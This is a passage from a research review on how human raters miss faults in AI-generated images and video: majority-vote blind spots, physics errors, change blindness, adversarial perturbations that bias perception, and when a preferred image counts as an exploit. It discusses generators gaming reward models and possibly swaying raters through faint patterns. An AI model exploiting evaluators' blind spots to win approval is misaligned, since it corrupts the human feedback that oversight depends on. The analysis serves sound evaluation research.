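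Experience with AI images may help people recognise them more than training in design does. *Human vs. AI* (2024) found that people who reported more experience viewing and making AI images tended to be better at recognising them. Practice could explain this, although people who are good at noticing visual details may also be more interested in such images.

Direct comparisons of experts and crowds are less informative about faults. *PrefGen* (2025) repeated an expert study with 50 online workers, who preferred the paper's own method by wider margins than the experts did. The paper suggests that crowd workers rely more on colour, style and first impressions, but the study didn't test this. In *ImageReward*, pairs of researchers agreed 71% of the time and pairs of annotators 65%, but individuals varied enough that the difference may not mean much. The researchers may also have agreed more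 because they had written the rules.

There is some evidence that experienced viewers are better at recognising generated pictures, and clearer evidence that designers want different things from what existing scorers reward. To separate the ability to notice faults from taste, researchers would have to show artists and crowd workers the same pictures with known faults, ask which they prefer, and then ask them to point out anything wrong.

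### When most raters miss the same fault

Collecting several votes for each picture removes some of the noise, because annotators rarely share the same slip or odd preference. In *ImageReward*, a single annotator agreed with a researcher 65% of the time, compared with 73% for the majority choice of several annotators.

It doesn't work for a fault that most people miss. Suppose a picture contains a malformed hand, and each rater has a 30% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five notice is

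10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

A majority of a five-rater panel reports the hand about 16% of the time, roughly half as often as a single rater, and larger panels report it even less often.

| Chance that one rater notices | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 97% |

*Alchemist* (2025) describes an evaluation in which trained assessors compared pictures separately for defects, aesthetics, complexity and match with the prompt, and the majority of three assessors decided each result.

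Some pictures are much harder to judge than others. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, accuracy ranged from 26% for the most deceptive picture to 87% for the easiest. If people's answers were independent, taking the majority vote of five people would lower accuracy to 11% on the most deceptive picture and raise it to 98% on the easiest.

Missed faults distort an ordinary preference vote less, because raters who miss the hand still have to choose a picture. If the two pictures are otherwise equally good, these raters split evenly. Adding half of the 70% who miss the hand to the 30% who notice it gives the clean picture 65% of votes, and a majority of five chooses it 76% of the time. But if the faulty picture is also more attractive, and 80% of those who miss the hand prefer it, the clean one gets 44% of votes and wins only 39% of panels. Adding raters would then make the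 wrong result more likely. Mannering and colleagues measured a bias of this kind, a pull towards attractive faces that many raters share.

Keeping only pairs on which raters agree can make the blind spot worse. HPSv3's 95% confidence filter covered only the pairs judged by its developers' own annotators, a little under half of the training data. In one example that passed the filter, eight of nine raters had agreed. Suppose a pair passes when at least eight of nine raters agree, and raters prefer the faulty picture unless they notice the fault. If 30% of people notice the fault, the faulty picture passes as the winner about 20% of the time, and most such pairs are dropped. If only 5% notice, it passes as the winner 93% of the time. The filter therefore discards many pairs with faults that some people can see, but keeps most pairs with faults that almost nobody sees, with the faulty picture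 recorded as the winner.

A better rule for catching faults may be to inspect any picture that even one rater flags. If five independent raters each notice a malformed hand 30% of the time, at least one will flag it 83% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of well-formed hands, a panel of five will send 23% of them for another look, and a rater as strict as the designer who reported major failures in 26% of pictures could send many more.

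## Physics and continuity errors that viewers of generated video miss

A rater can study a malformed hand in a still image for as long as they like, but in a video the hand may be malformed for only a moment. Suppose a generated clip shows someone lifting a coffee cup from a café table. If the cup's handle passes through the person's thumb for six frames at 24 frames per second, the error lasts a quarter of a second, and most viewers will probably be watching the person's face. If a croissant on the table disappears while the person's arm is hiding it, every frame looks fine on its own, and viewers can notice the error only if they remember the croissant.

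Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people. Each person first watched 20 five-second clips as they would watch anything online, and described each one in a sentence. They then watched 20 more and tried to pick out the ones made by AI. Half the clips in each part were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated the rest. In one generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon, and the stick turns into two. People watching normally looked mostly at the bursting balloon and then at its remains on the table, while people searching for signs of AI looked more at the stick. In another clip, a tennis ball turns from green to brown while an orange ball rolls quickly past. People who thought this clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture.

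These are two selected examples, and people always did the search task second, so practice may have changed how they viewed the clips. But a rater choosing the nicer of two clips has little more reason to search than people had in the first task. Even when searching, people classified only 66.4% of the clips correctly.

### Changes that people don't see

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change between one view and the next. *Change blindness* (Simons and Levin, 1997) reviews experiments that altered a picture while the viewer's eyes were moving, and notes that film editors had already observed the effect informally. A change normally produces a flicker of movement that attracts attention. An eye movement or a cut hides the flicker, so the viewer has to compare the new view with a memory of the old one.

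In *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, Levin and Simons tested whether people also miss changes to things they are watching. In one of their films, described in *Demystifying visual awareness*, two women talk at a table. From one shot to the next, one woman's scarf disappears, the other's arms move, and their plates change. Viewers often missed changes like these.

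Viewers can also miss a change that happens without a cut, if it is slow enough. In one experiment in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, 58 people watched videos in which something gradually changed colour, and reported any changes they had noticed. They detected 4 of the 174 slow changes (2.3%), and nobody detected more than one.

Large, sudden breaks are much easier to notice than gradual changes. *Spatiotemporal jump detection during continuous film viewing* describes two experiments in which silent film clips skipped forwards or backwards as the viewer's eyes moved. Across the two experiments, viewers detected 65% and 75% of the forward jumps, and 75% and 90% of the backward ones. If people watch generated clips in the same way, they will usually mark down a scene that jumps, but rarely one in which a cup slowly changes colour. Training on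 their votes would teach a generator to avoid jumps without teaching it to keep colours steady.

### What people know about physics

Viewers need knowledge as well as memory to recognise some faults. Intuitive physics is the understanding of the physical world that people have without formal training, and psychologists disagree about how accurate it is. According to the review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, researchers used to generally accept that everyday experience gives people an inaccurate picture of physics. Under a newer theory, experience is a reliable guide, and many of the errors in early studies came from asking abstract, unrealistic questions.

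*Tangled Physics* illustrates the dispute with a weight cut loose from a swinging pendulum. People who had to draw the weight's path made striking errors. In a later experiment, people who saw the pendulum moving and had to catch the weight in a cup were much more accurate. A realistic video also shows a moving scene, so viewers may know enough physics to recognise most visible faults but miss them because they were looking elsewhere or had forgotten an earlier frame. However, raters only watch the video, and the same paper cites a proposal that people judge physics better when they take part in the action than when they solve a problem from the outside.

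### Kinds of fault

In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) sorted the faults in generated clips into categories such as failed contact and broken cause and effect. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar list to make clips of impossible events on purpose.

| Kind of fault | What goes wrong | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Objects react without touching, or pass through each other | Dominoes fall although the ball never touches them | Zhao and colleagues |
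| Object permanence | Something appears, vanishes or multiplies | A ball vanishes after going behind something | Zhao and colleagues |
| Cause and effect | An effect comes before its cause | An object breaks before the bullet hits it | Zhang and colleagues |
| Conservation of matter | The amount of material changes | A crushed cucumber produces far more pulp than its own volume | Zhang and colleagues |
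| Motion | Something speeds up, stops or turns without a force | A stationary toy duck starts to move by itself | Zhao and colleagues |
| Continuity over time | Colour, texture or shape changes for no reason | A tennis ball turns from green to brown | Shi and colleagues |

Expert annotators marked two faults in a *Physion-Eval* clip of melting ice. Water sprays from the ice with no visible cause, and later the ice grows as it melts. The ice should shrink until it is gone, and the total volume of ice and water should also fall slightly, because 100 grams of ice takes up about 109 cubic centimetres and the water it becomes takes up 100.

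The ice's growth is harder to see than the spray, which is sudden and might catch a viewer's eye. If the ice grew by 20% over five seconds at 24 frames per second, it would grow only about 0.15% per frame. Nearly everyone knows that melting ice shrinks, but to notice the error, a viewer has to remember how big the piece was at the start.

### What trained annotators found

For *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues chose 2,486 real clips that clearly show a physical process, such as pouring, cutting or breaking. Five generators then made their own versions from each clip's opening frame and a caption. Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees took six training sessions and worked with slow-motion playback. Two annotators checked each video independently, then one of 38 senior annotators reviewed their work and settled any disagreements. The annotators wrote 10,990 explanations of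 what was wrong and recorded the time of each fault to a tenth of a second.

The annotators found at least one fault in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones, which show kitchen tasks from the point of view of the person doing them.

| Generator | Third-person videos with a fault | First-person videos with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
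| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

These rates don't apply to generated video in general, because the researchers picked scenes in which physics matters. A video counted if it had even one barely noticeable fault, though severity averaged just over 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The counts also don't measure what ordinary raters miss, because these annotators were trained, could use slow motion and were told to look for faults.

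An older benchmark shows how much such figures depend on the task. For *VIDEOPHY*, Bansal, Lin and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 crowd workers who had studied high-school physics. The workers judged, yes or no, whether each clip matched its caption and whether it followed everyday physics. They didn't have to name what was wrong, because that would have taken longer and cost more. The best of 12 generators passed both tests on 39.6% of prompts. In *Physion-Eval*, only 26.2% of the best generator's third-person videos were fault-free. Generators probably didn't get worse at physics between 2024 and 2026, but the scenes were different, and the later annotators had better tools and had to search for specific faults.

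A single physics score can also hide what kind of failure occurred. For *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026), annotators gave 439 generated robot videos separate scores for whether the visible physics was plausible and whether the robot completed its task. For 119 of the videos, they also judged whether the result showed a property that the prompt stated but the opening frame did not reveal. One prompt described the tea in an ordinary teapot as thick, like molasses. In the video generated by Wan 2.2, the tea poured like water, yet the video received the highest plausibility score.

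Of the 47 videos in this group that looked plausible, 34 ignored the stated property. A viewer who hasn't seen the prompt can't detect this failure. Videos that followed the stated property also had errors, and 15 of those 28 were physically implausible. In one of these, an extremely heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed where it was, but the robot's hand passed through it.

### What untrained viewers noticed

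Zhang and colleagues also tested intuitive physics on generated video directly. They selected videos with clear faults, mixed them with an equal number of real ones, and asked 16 untrained viewers whether each looked physically realistic. They summarised more than 12,000 judgments with a difference called Youden's J:

J = share of real videos judged realistic − share of faulty videos judged realistic

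J is the percentage of real videos that viewers accepted minus the percentage of faulty ones they accepted. It ranged from 24.9 to 37.1 points for third-person videos and from 48.4 to 61.8 points for first-person ones, depending on the generator.

The researchers' conclusion that untrained people reliably detect these faults seems too strong for third-person videos. The lowest figure was 24.9 points, for Kling 2.5, which means that viewers either accepted more than half of the faulty videos or rejected more than a quarter of the real ones. They did better on first-person videos, accepting at most about 52% of any generator's faulty ones. These viewers were looking for clear faults, so raters choosing between ordinary videos would probably miss more.

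Viewers were generally better at judging solid objects that move or change shape than at judging light or heat. J was also higher when the physical process was faster. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that generators have more trouble with fast processes, but the reason may also be that people are worse at noticing slow faults, as change blindness suggests.

The researchers gave the same task to ten vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The highest J was 19.1 points for third-person videos and 9.8 for first-person ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed about 74% of the faulty third-person videos and 90% of the first-person ones. In tests on a few of the models, sampling more frames or allowing more reasoning made little difference. For the video of melting ice, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong time and cited a nonexistent shadow as the fault. These models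 were current in early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Expectations may explain some of these mistakes. Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-4o the dominoes that fall without being touched, and it described the ball passing its energy to them. VideoLLaMA3 also made this kind of mistake, but it correctly reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame.

Replay and slow motion should help people notice faults, but published comparisons with a single viewing at normal speed are hard to find. *GeneVA* (2025) describes a dataset whose participants could all jump to any frame while marking faults, so it can't show how much this helped. Participants could mark at most five faults per video, a limit meant to focus them on those that viewers were likely to notice. The *Physion-Eval* videos would suit a comparison because the time of each fault is already recorded.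 Raters could watch once at normal speed, with replay, or at half speed, and researchers could see which faults changed their votes.

### What votes do to motion

Raters do notice many faults in moving scenes, and training on their votes can teach a generator to produce less movement. For *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) generated two five-second videos for each of 30,000 prompts and asked annotators to choose the better one or mark a tie. Often one video was clean but almost still, while the other had the requested movement but also distorted limbs or flicker. Annotators tended to choose the clean one.

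The researchers then trained a generator directly on the votes and tested it on 419 prompts about people in motion. An automatic scorer called VisionReward gave these results.

| Generator | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.112 | 0.154 | 0.840 |
| Trained on ordinary votes | 0.172 | 0.239 | 0.709 |
| DenseDPO | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.858 |

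Training on ordinary votes improved visual quality and reduced motion, but the table doesn't show that physics got worse. The consistency score, which covers physics, stability and whether objects keep their form, went up. Part of that rise may come from the reduced motion, because objects that barely move have fewer chances to collide, fall or vanish. A generator could therefore score better without depicting collisions any more accurately.

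DenseDPO, the researchers' own method, makes both videos in a pair by adding noise to the same real video and having the generator remove it in two different ways. The main movements therefore match, so annotators can't favour the one with less motion. Annotators also vote on each second separately. In more than 60% of pairs, each video was better for at least one second, which a single vote would have hidden. DenseDPO kept the original amount of motion and most of the other gains, using a third as many labelled pairs.

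In this experiment, having people judge videos one second at a time apparently didn't improve their overall verdicts. When the researchers combined the votes on each second into one majority verdict per video, training on those verdicts worked about as well as training on votes for whole videos. The benefit of per-second votes came from training the generator on which seconds were better.

People don't seem to like stillness for its own sake. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) describes a video editor that lost 61% of its motion during training on an automatic reward, while its score for matching the text improved. In human comparisons designed to test the effect of tampering with motion, an existing motion-quality scorer matched the majority's choice only 23% of the time, while a scorer built to measure changes between frames matched it 87% of the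 time. The editor's loss of motion looks like a scorer exploit, since fresh raters disagreed with the scorer. In the DenseDPO experiment, raters did favour stiller videos, probably because those were also cleaner.

Even a careful physics score can favor videos in which little moves, so a developer who trained a generator on plausibility alone would reward it for avoiding motion. In *PhysicsLENS*, a generator called MAGI had the highest average plausibility on prompts with hidden properties, at 3.1 out of 4, but the robots in its videos often hardly moved and completed only 6.7% of their tasks. Robots in HunyuanVideo 1.5's videos completed 72.4%, but its plausibility score was 2.2.

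The evidence that preference training makes physics worse is much weaker than the evidence about motion. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of post-training, warns that existing rewards favour sharp, stable videos and often miss subtle errors, such as objects that slide or pass into each other. *LikePhys* (2025) found almost no correlation between generators' aesthetic quality and their errors on a physics test (r = −0.05). Zhang and colleagues suggest that commercial developers' emphasis on looks may explain why Wan 2.2, an open model, had the fewest faulty first-person videos, but they didn't test this. To show that votes were responsible, experts would have to count the faults in one generator's videos before and after preference training, with the amount of motion held equal.

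Some developers reward movement and physics separately. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes six rewards, including one for physical plausibility and another that penalises artificial slow motion. For visual quality, however, the system relies on HPSv3, which was trained on people's choices between still images.

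## Small image changes that bias human perception

Viewers who look again can point to an extra finger or a vanished croissant, but an image can also affect their judgment through a faint pattern spread across all its pixels, which most would take for noise if they noticed it at all. An adversarial perturbation is a small image change computed to push a classifier towards a chosen answer. A network that correctly labels a photograph of an elephant may label the altered copy a clock with high confidence, although people see the same elephant in both. Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation by the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 255.

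DRaFT's "cat" experiment showed that training a generator with rewards from a classifier can produce images of this kind. If human vision has similar weaknesses, training on people's votes might exploit them too, and raters could not report a fault that influences them without their knowledge.

Researchers can't compute a perturbation against a human brain as they can against a network. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) explains why perturbations made for networks might affect people anyway. A perturbation that fools one network often fools others with a different design or different training images, and one that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. A pattern that works this widely probably doesn't depend on one network's quirks. It may contain some real visual evidence for the wrong answer,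 such as a trace of the target's texture or outline, and human vision may rely on the same evidence. Some of the most widely effective perturbations look slightly like their targets. For example, people found computer-like features in an image of a cat that had been altered so that networks would classify it as a computer.

### A fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people in a dimly lit room. An image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, cut short the brain's processing of the image. The person then pressed one of two buttons to say whether the image had shown a cat or a dog. In other sessions, the choice was between spiders and snakes, or between broccoli and cabbage.

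The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, which was enough to notice but not enough to change what an unhurried person would call the animal. They made people less accurate, but any visible disturbance might do that, so the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation added upside down. This control contains the same amount of disturbance, but the pattern no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the aligned perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

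People also made more mistakes with the aligned version than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and gives the increase as 4 to 9 percentage points. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

Even with this control, the aligned pattern might have covered up useful parts of the animal. Another condition addresses this by making both answers wrong. Someone sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane, altered to make networks answer "dog", and still have to press one of the two buttons. If the perturbation merely blurred or hid the aeroplane, it would give no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". In all three groups of images, people chose the answer that the perturbation favoured more than half the time, so it had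 steered their choice as well as making the image harder to see.

The perturbations reliably steered people's quick answers, but not their slowest ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may have been more confident when the perturbation worked well. The experiment doesn't establish how the perturbations worked, although the researchers noticed that many altered textures or disrupted the edges of objects.

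### Without a time limit

Raters view images for seconds rather than milliseconds, so an effect that disappears with longer viewing would have little influence on their ratings. Veerabadran and colleagues first repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for aligned perturbations and 8.9% for flipped ones. The researchers acknowledge that some of this difference, and some of the original effect, may come from the perturbations hiding image detail.

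Their main experiments avoid the problem by showing people two nearly identical versions of one picture, each perturbed differently, and asking which looks more like a cat, a bottle or some other target. There is no time limit. Both versions show the same thing, so the picture's real content can't decide the answer. The largest permitted change was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. The three designs are easiest to compare when the target is a cat.

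| Original picture | First version | Second version | Participants | Choices above 50% in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Pushed towards "cat" | Pushed away from "cat" | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Something else | Pushed towards "cat" | Same perturbation, mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Something else | Pushed towards "cat" | Pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

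Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, a perturbation could make a picture of a cat more cat-like just by sharpening it. In the second, the aligned perturbation distorted the picture more visibly than the mirrored one, although a control experiment indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis. The third rules out both explanations. When shown the same pair of images, people leaned towards one version when asked which was more like a cat and towards the other when asked which was more like a truck. A general difference in sharpness or distortion can't produce opposite answers. However, asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is odd, and people may have interpreted the question differently.

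The bias grew with the size of the change but was still present at 2 levels out of 255. At that size, people in the third experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Participants still made relatively few errors when naming what a single perturbed image showed, even at 16 levels.

The experiments show a small, repeatable influence on a forced choice between almost identical pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to complex statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. Their comparison of two types of network gave some support for this. People more often chose images made with networks that rely more on shape, and those perturbations tended to follow the edges in the original picture. But the correlation between an image's effect on people and its effect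 on a separate network was weak, at 0.13 to 0.29 across the three experiments.

Both teams also suggest that perturbations could change how people feel about a picture, for instance by making a politician look more trustworthy. Neither tested this. Their participants judged resemblance to animals and objects, and a pattern that makes an omelette look very slightly more like a cat might not make it more appealing.

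### Larger changes and ambiguous pictures

Somewhat larger changes, made with a different kind of network, can have much stronger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks, which learn to keep their answer when an image changes slightly. Online participants saw each altered image for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose among nine kinds of animal.

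At the largest change in the main range, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people reported that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect, so the result depends on the network as well as the size of the change.

Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change instead of the change at each pixel. They added up the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the square root:

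total change = √(sum of squared changes) ≤ 30

Two typical photographs differ by about 130 on this measure, so the altered image was still much closer to its original than to an unrelated picture. A difference of 30 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values changes each one by about 20 levels out of 255. This is more than the maximum change to any pixel in the unhurried experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, so the two results don't involve equally subtle changes.

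Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers, which suggests the effect doesn't require an extremely brief glimpse. However, raters often take several seconds. The participants had to choose one of nine animals, so they couldn't give an answer such as "a dog with odd markings".

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7, instead of starting from a clear photograph. Neural networks classified these images with low confidence or differently from one another. The researchers then asked people to name the digits and, after exclusions, had 116,715 answers from 246 people. For close to 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, although people often heavily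 favoured one of the two.

The researchers then adjusted networks to predict the answers of particular people, and used these networks to make digits that two people should read differently. They tested the images on 18 people in 18 pairings. The rate at which a pair split between the two intended digits was about 3 percentage points higher than with the earlier images. Among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 percentage points.

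These modest gains suggest that some perceptual weaknesses are specific to individuals. A preference model trained on everyone's votes could not easily learn an effect that pushes one voter towards a picture and another away from it, because the votes would largely cancel out. Patterns that push most people the same way would be easier to learn. Veerabadran and colleagues found that some images influenced separate groups of participants in the same direction.

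### How closely people and networks agree

If people and networks processed images in much the same way, a pattern that raised a network's score would often sway people too. Researchers disagree about how similar the processing is.

Zhou and Firestone (2019) argue in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people and neural networks overlap substantially in how they classify such images. They showed people 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, and asked them to guess the label. When the options were the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants matched the network more often than chance.

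Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the 88% figure gives a different impression from average agreement with the network, because it measures how many people did slightly better than guessing. A participant who matched the network on 2 of 48 images counted as agreeing, and so did half of those who matched it on exactly one. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would "agree" with the network.

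| Test by Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images resembling television static, 8 choices | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 labels | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 73% | 50% |
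| Altered 3D objects | 60% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance in every test, but Dujmović and colleagues thought that people were often making educated guesses from colour or shape. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a glowing orange curve a volcano. Volcano is an easy choice if the alternatives are a computer keyboard and a baseball, but a harder one if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. When the researchers replaced random alternatives with plausible ones like these, average agreement on ten patterns fell from 49.8% to 28.5% (chance was 25%). With their own static-like images, agreement was no better than chance.

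Part of the dispute is about what it means for people to agree with a classifier. Zhou and Firestone point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick a label. Their participants may have been reporting only that an image looked like something, and so may people who say that one omelette looks more like a cat than another. Such a resemblance could still influence a vote, but it is much weaker evidence that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

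In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four newer classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, the method that had produced large effects on people in 2023. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car", then had 60 people choose between the same two labels with no time limit. Each person's answer matched the majority of the other viewers about 85% to 87% of the time, but the classifiers matched people on only 48.6% to 51.3% of answers.

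That second result is less bad than it sounds, because the two classifiers always disagreed. Whichever label a person chose, it matched one classifier and not the other, so the four averages had to centre on 50%. The result does show that none of the four did clearly better than its rivals. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other classifiers that the researchers did not use to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

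This is compatible with the large effects that Gaziv and colleagues found. Adversarial training controls a network's answers for images close to ordinary photographs, but Reznik and colleagues argue that it gives little guidance further away, where many of their own images lie. A network can therefore help researchers find some changes that affect people, even if it is a poor guide to human vision in general. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) reports that the overlap extends beyond classifiers to image generators, whose prediction errors follow some human sensitivities, including those to shadows and lighting.

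### When is an unhurried viewer wrong?

Researchers can say that an image fooled someone only if they know the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues took the right answer to be the label that people gave the original picture, and assumed that a small perturbation did not change it. They could support this assumption by letting people look for longer. If a person says "snake" after a fifteenth of a second but everyone with more time says "spider", the hurried answer was a mistake.

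When viewers have no time limit, their labels can't be checked against a slower and better human judgment. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog until everyone who studies it calls it a bird. They may all be wrong, or the change may have added enough of a beak and feathers that the image now shows a bird. Collecting more human labels can't settle which is true, because people would call it a bird in either case. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that any attempt to fool people with no time limit will need a better source of truth than human labelling.

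A dog stood in front of the camera, but the altered image is no longer a photograph of any real scene, so the photograph's origin is only limited help in judging whether people's reports are errors. The same difficulty affects the 90% figure from Gaziv and colleagues. It shows that the changes altered what people reported, but not that those reports were wrong, since some of the altered images contain recognisable features of the new animal.

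Veerabadran and colleagues asked people which of two omelette images looked more like a cat. Neither image shows a cat, so the question has no right answer, and the researchers only needed to show that the perturbation changed people's choices. Their results are therefore evidence that perturbations influence unhurried people, but not that perturbations deceive them.

Some judgments can be checked independently. A ruler can show that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length even if everyone sees one as longer. A generated picture has no real scene to compare it with, so the closest equivalents are the prompt and whatever can be counted or measured in the image. If the prompt asks for three cups and the picture has four, a panel that unanimously reports three is wrong. But no such measurement can show that people are wrong to find one café picture nicer than another.

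### Could preference training find these effects?

No published study appears to show that a generator trained on human preferences has learned perturbations that sway people. The experiments above used perturbations deliberately optimised against classifiers, and participants said what an image showed or resembled, not which image they liked.

The documented cases in preference training involve the preference model that scores the images, not human raters. Work by He and colleagues lists visual noise among the ways generators have gained undeserved scores, and Kim and Sim describe an attack that also targets the preference model. A perturbation that worked on human raters would make them prefer an image for a reason they could not see.

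*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about preferences. It repeatedly edited pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates to make a vision-language model more likely to choose them, while keeping the main subject recognisable. In an online experiment with 154 participants, the edited pictures also shifted people's choices, so optimising an image for a machine's choice can make it more persuasive to people. But the edits changed visible things such as lighting and background, and people may simply have liked the better presentation. The experiment did not test whether patterns too faint to notice can also shift preferences.

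A weak effect would not be harmless just because it is weak. Suppose a faint pattern won 52% of votes against an otherwise identical picture, the same small advantage that Veerabadran and colleagues measured for resemblance at 2 levels. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is worth

log(0.52 / 0.48) ≈ 0.08 points

If one in 1,000 of the base model's pictures had the pattern, perfect training with β = 0.1 would raise this to only about one in 450, but with β = 0.02 it would rise to about one in 20. A pattern that barely affects any single vote could therefore become fairly common if the penalty is weak enough.

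This calculation relies on several assumptions that nobody has shown to be true. The pattern would have to shift most people's preferences in the same direction. The images that people voted on would have to contain it often enough for the preference model to learn it, even though ordinary pairs also differ in composition, colour and content, which probably matter far more to voters. The preference model would also have to be sensitive to such faint detail. Ban and colleagues added random noise to every pixel of the images they used to train their preference model, which may make it less able to detect faint patterns.

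Researchers could test for this effect by taking pictures from a generator before and after preference training and making copies with only the faintest detail altered. Fresh raters would choose between each picture and its copy, with no time limit, and a second group would try to tell the two apart. If raters consistently preferred the originals to the copies for the trained generator but not for the base model, and the second group could not see any difference, the generator would probably have learned a pattern during training that influences people without their noticing.

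## When an image people prefer counts as an exploit

Someone who learns that a faint pattern swayed their vote might want to take the vote back, or might look at the picture again and still like it. Whether the generator exploited them depends on what counts as a real preference. On one view, any sincere choice counts, and the generator should satisfy it. On the other, a choice counts only if the person would still make it with better information and after some reflection.

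### Sincere choices and informed ones

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working out what people want from what they buy, without guessing at their thoughts. This approach became known as revealed preference. Preference models apply it to pictures, since they learn only from which picture each person picked. The approach has a lot in its favour, because people usually know their own taste better than a developer does, and a picture that pleases its user has arguably served its purpose.

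People choose between options as they understand them. A rater who picks the café picture without noticing the loose handle thinks it shows an ordinary cup. The rater never considered whether a broken cup in good light is better than a whole cup in dull light, so the vote, though sincere, isn't evidence that they prefer the broken one.

John Harsanyi, another economist, drew this distinction in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). People's manifest preferences are the ones they act on, including any that rest on mistaken beliefs. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state to choose. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires, counting them as rational if they survive when the person repeatedly brings the relevant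 facts to mind as vividly as possible.

More information can also turn someone into a different sort of person. Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a fully informed version of you might have such different concerns that its verdicts would have no authority over you. A user who learned to spot every incoherent ornament in generated architecture might stop enjoying pictures that would otherwise have pleased them for years. Peter Railton had suggested a way round this in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what the informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. On this test, the trained viewer could find a picture unbearable and still agree that it would have suited them before the training.

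For this purpose, raters usually need only facts about the picture, the request and the intended use, which is far less than full information. Researchers can supply these facts in an experiment.

### Supernormal stimuli

Biologists can call a preference mistaken without asking anyone to reflect on it. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a signal that an animal normally responds to, and the animal may prefer it to the real thing. The idea is closely associated with Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal instinct. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* recounts the classic experiments, in which herring gull chicks responded more strongly to a false beak with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic beak. Adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube of the wrong colour rather than on an egg.

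The adult bird that sits on a cube is making a mistake, because sitting on eggs serves to hatch chicks and a cube won't hatch. The bird might still prefer the cube after any amount of inspection, so a test that checks whether the preference changes on reflection would miss the error.

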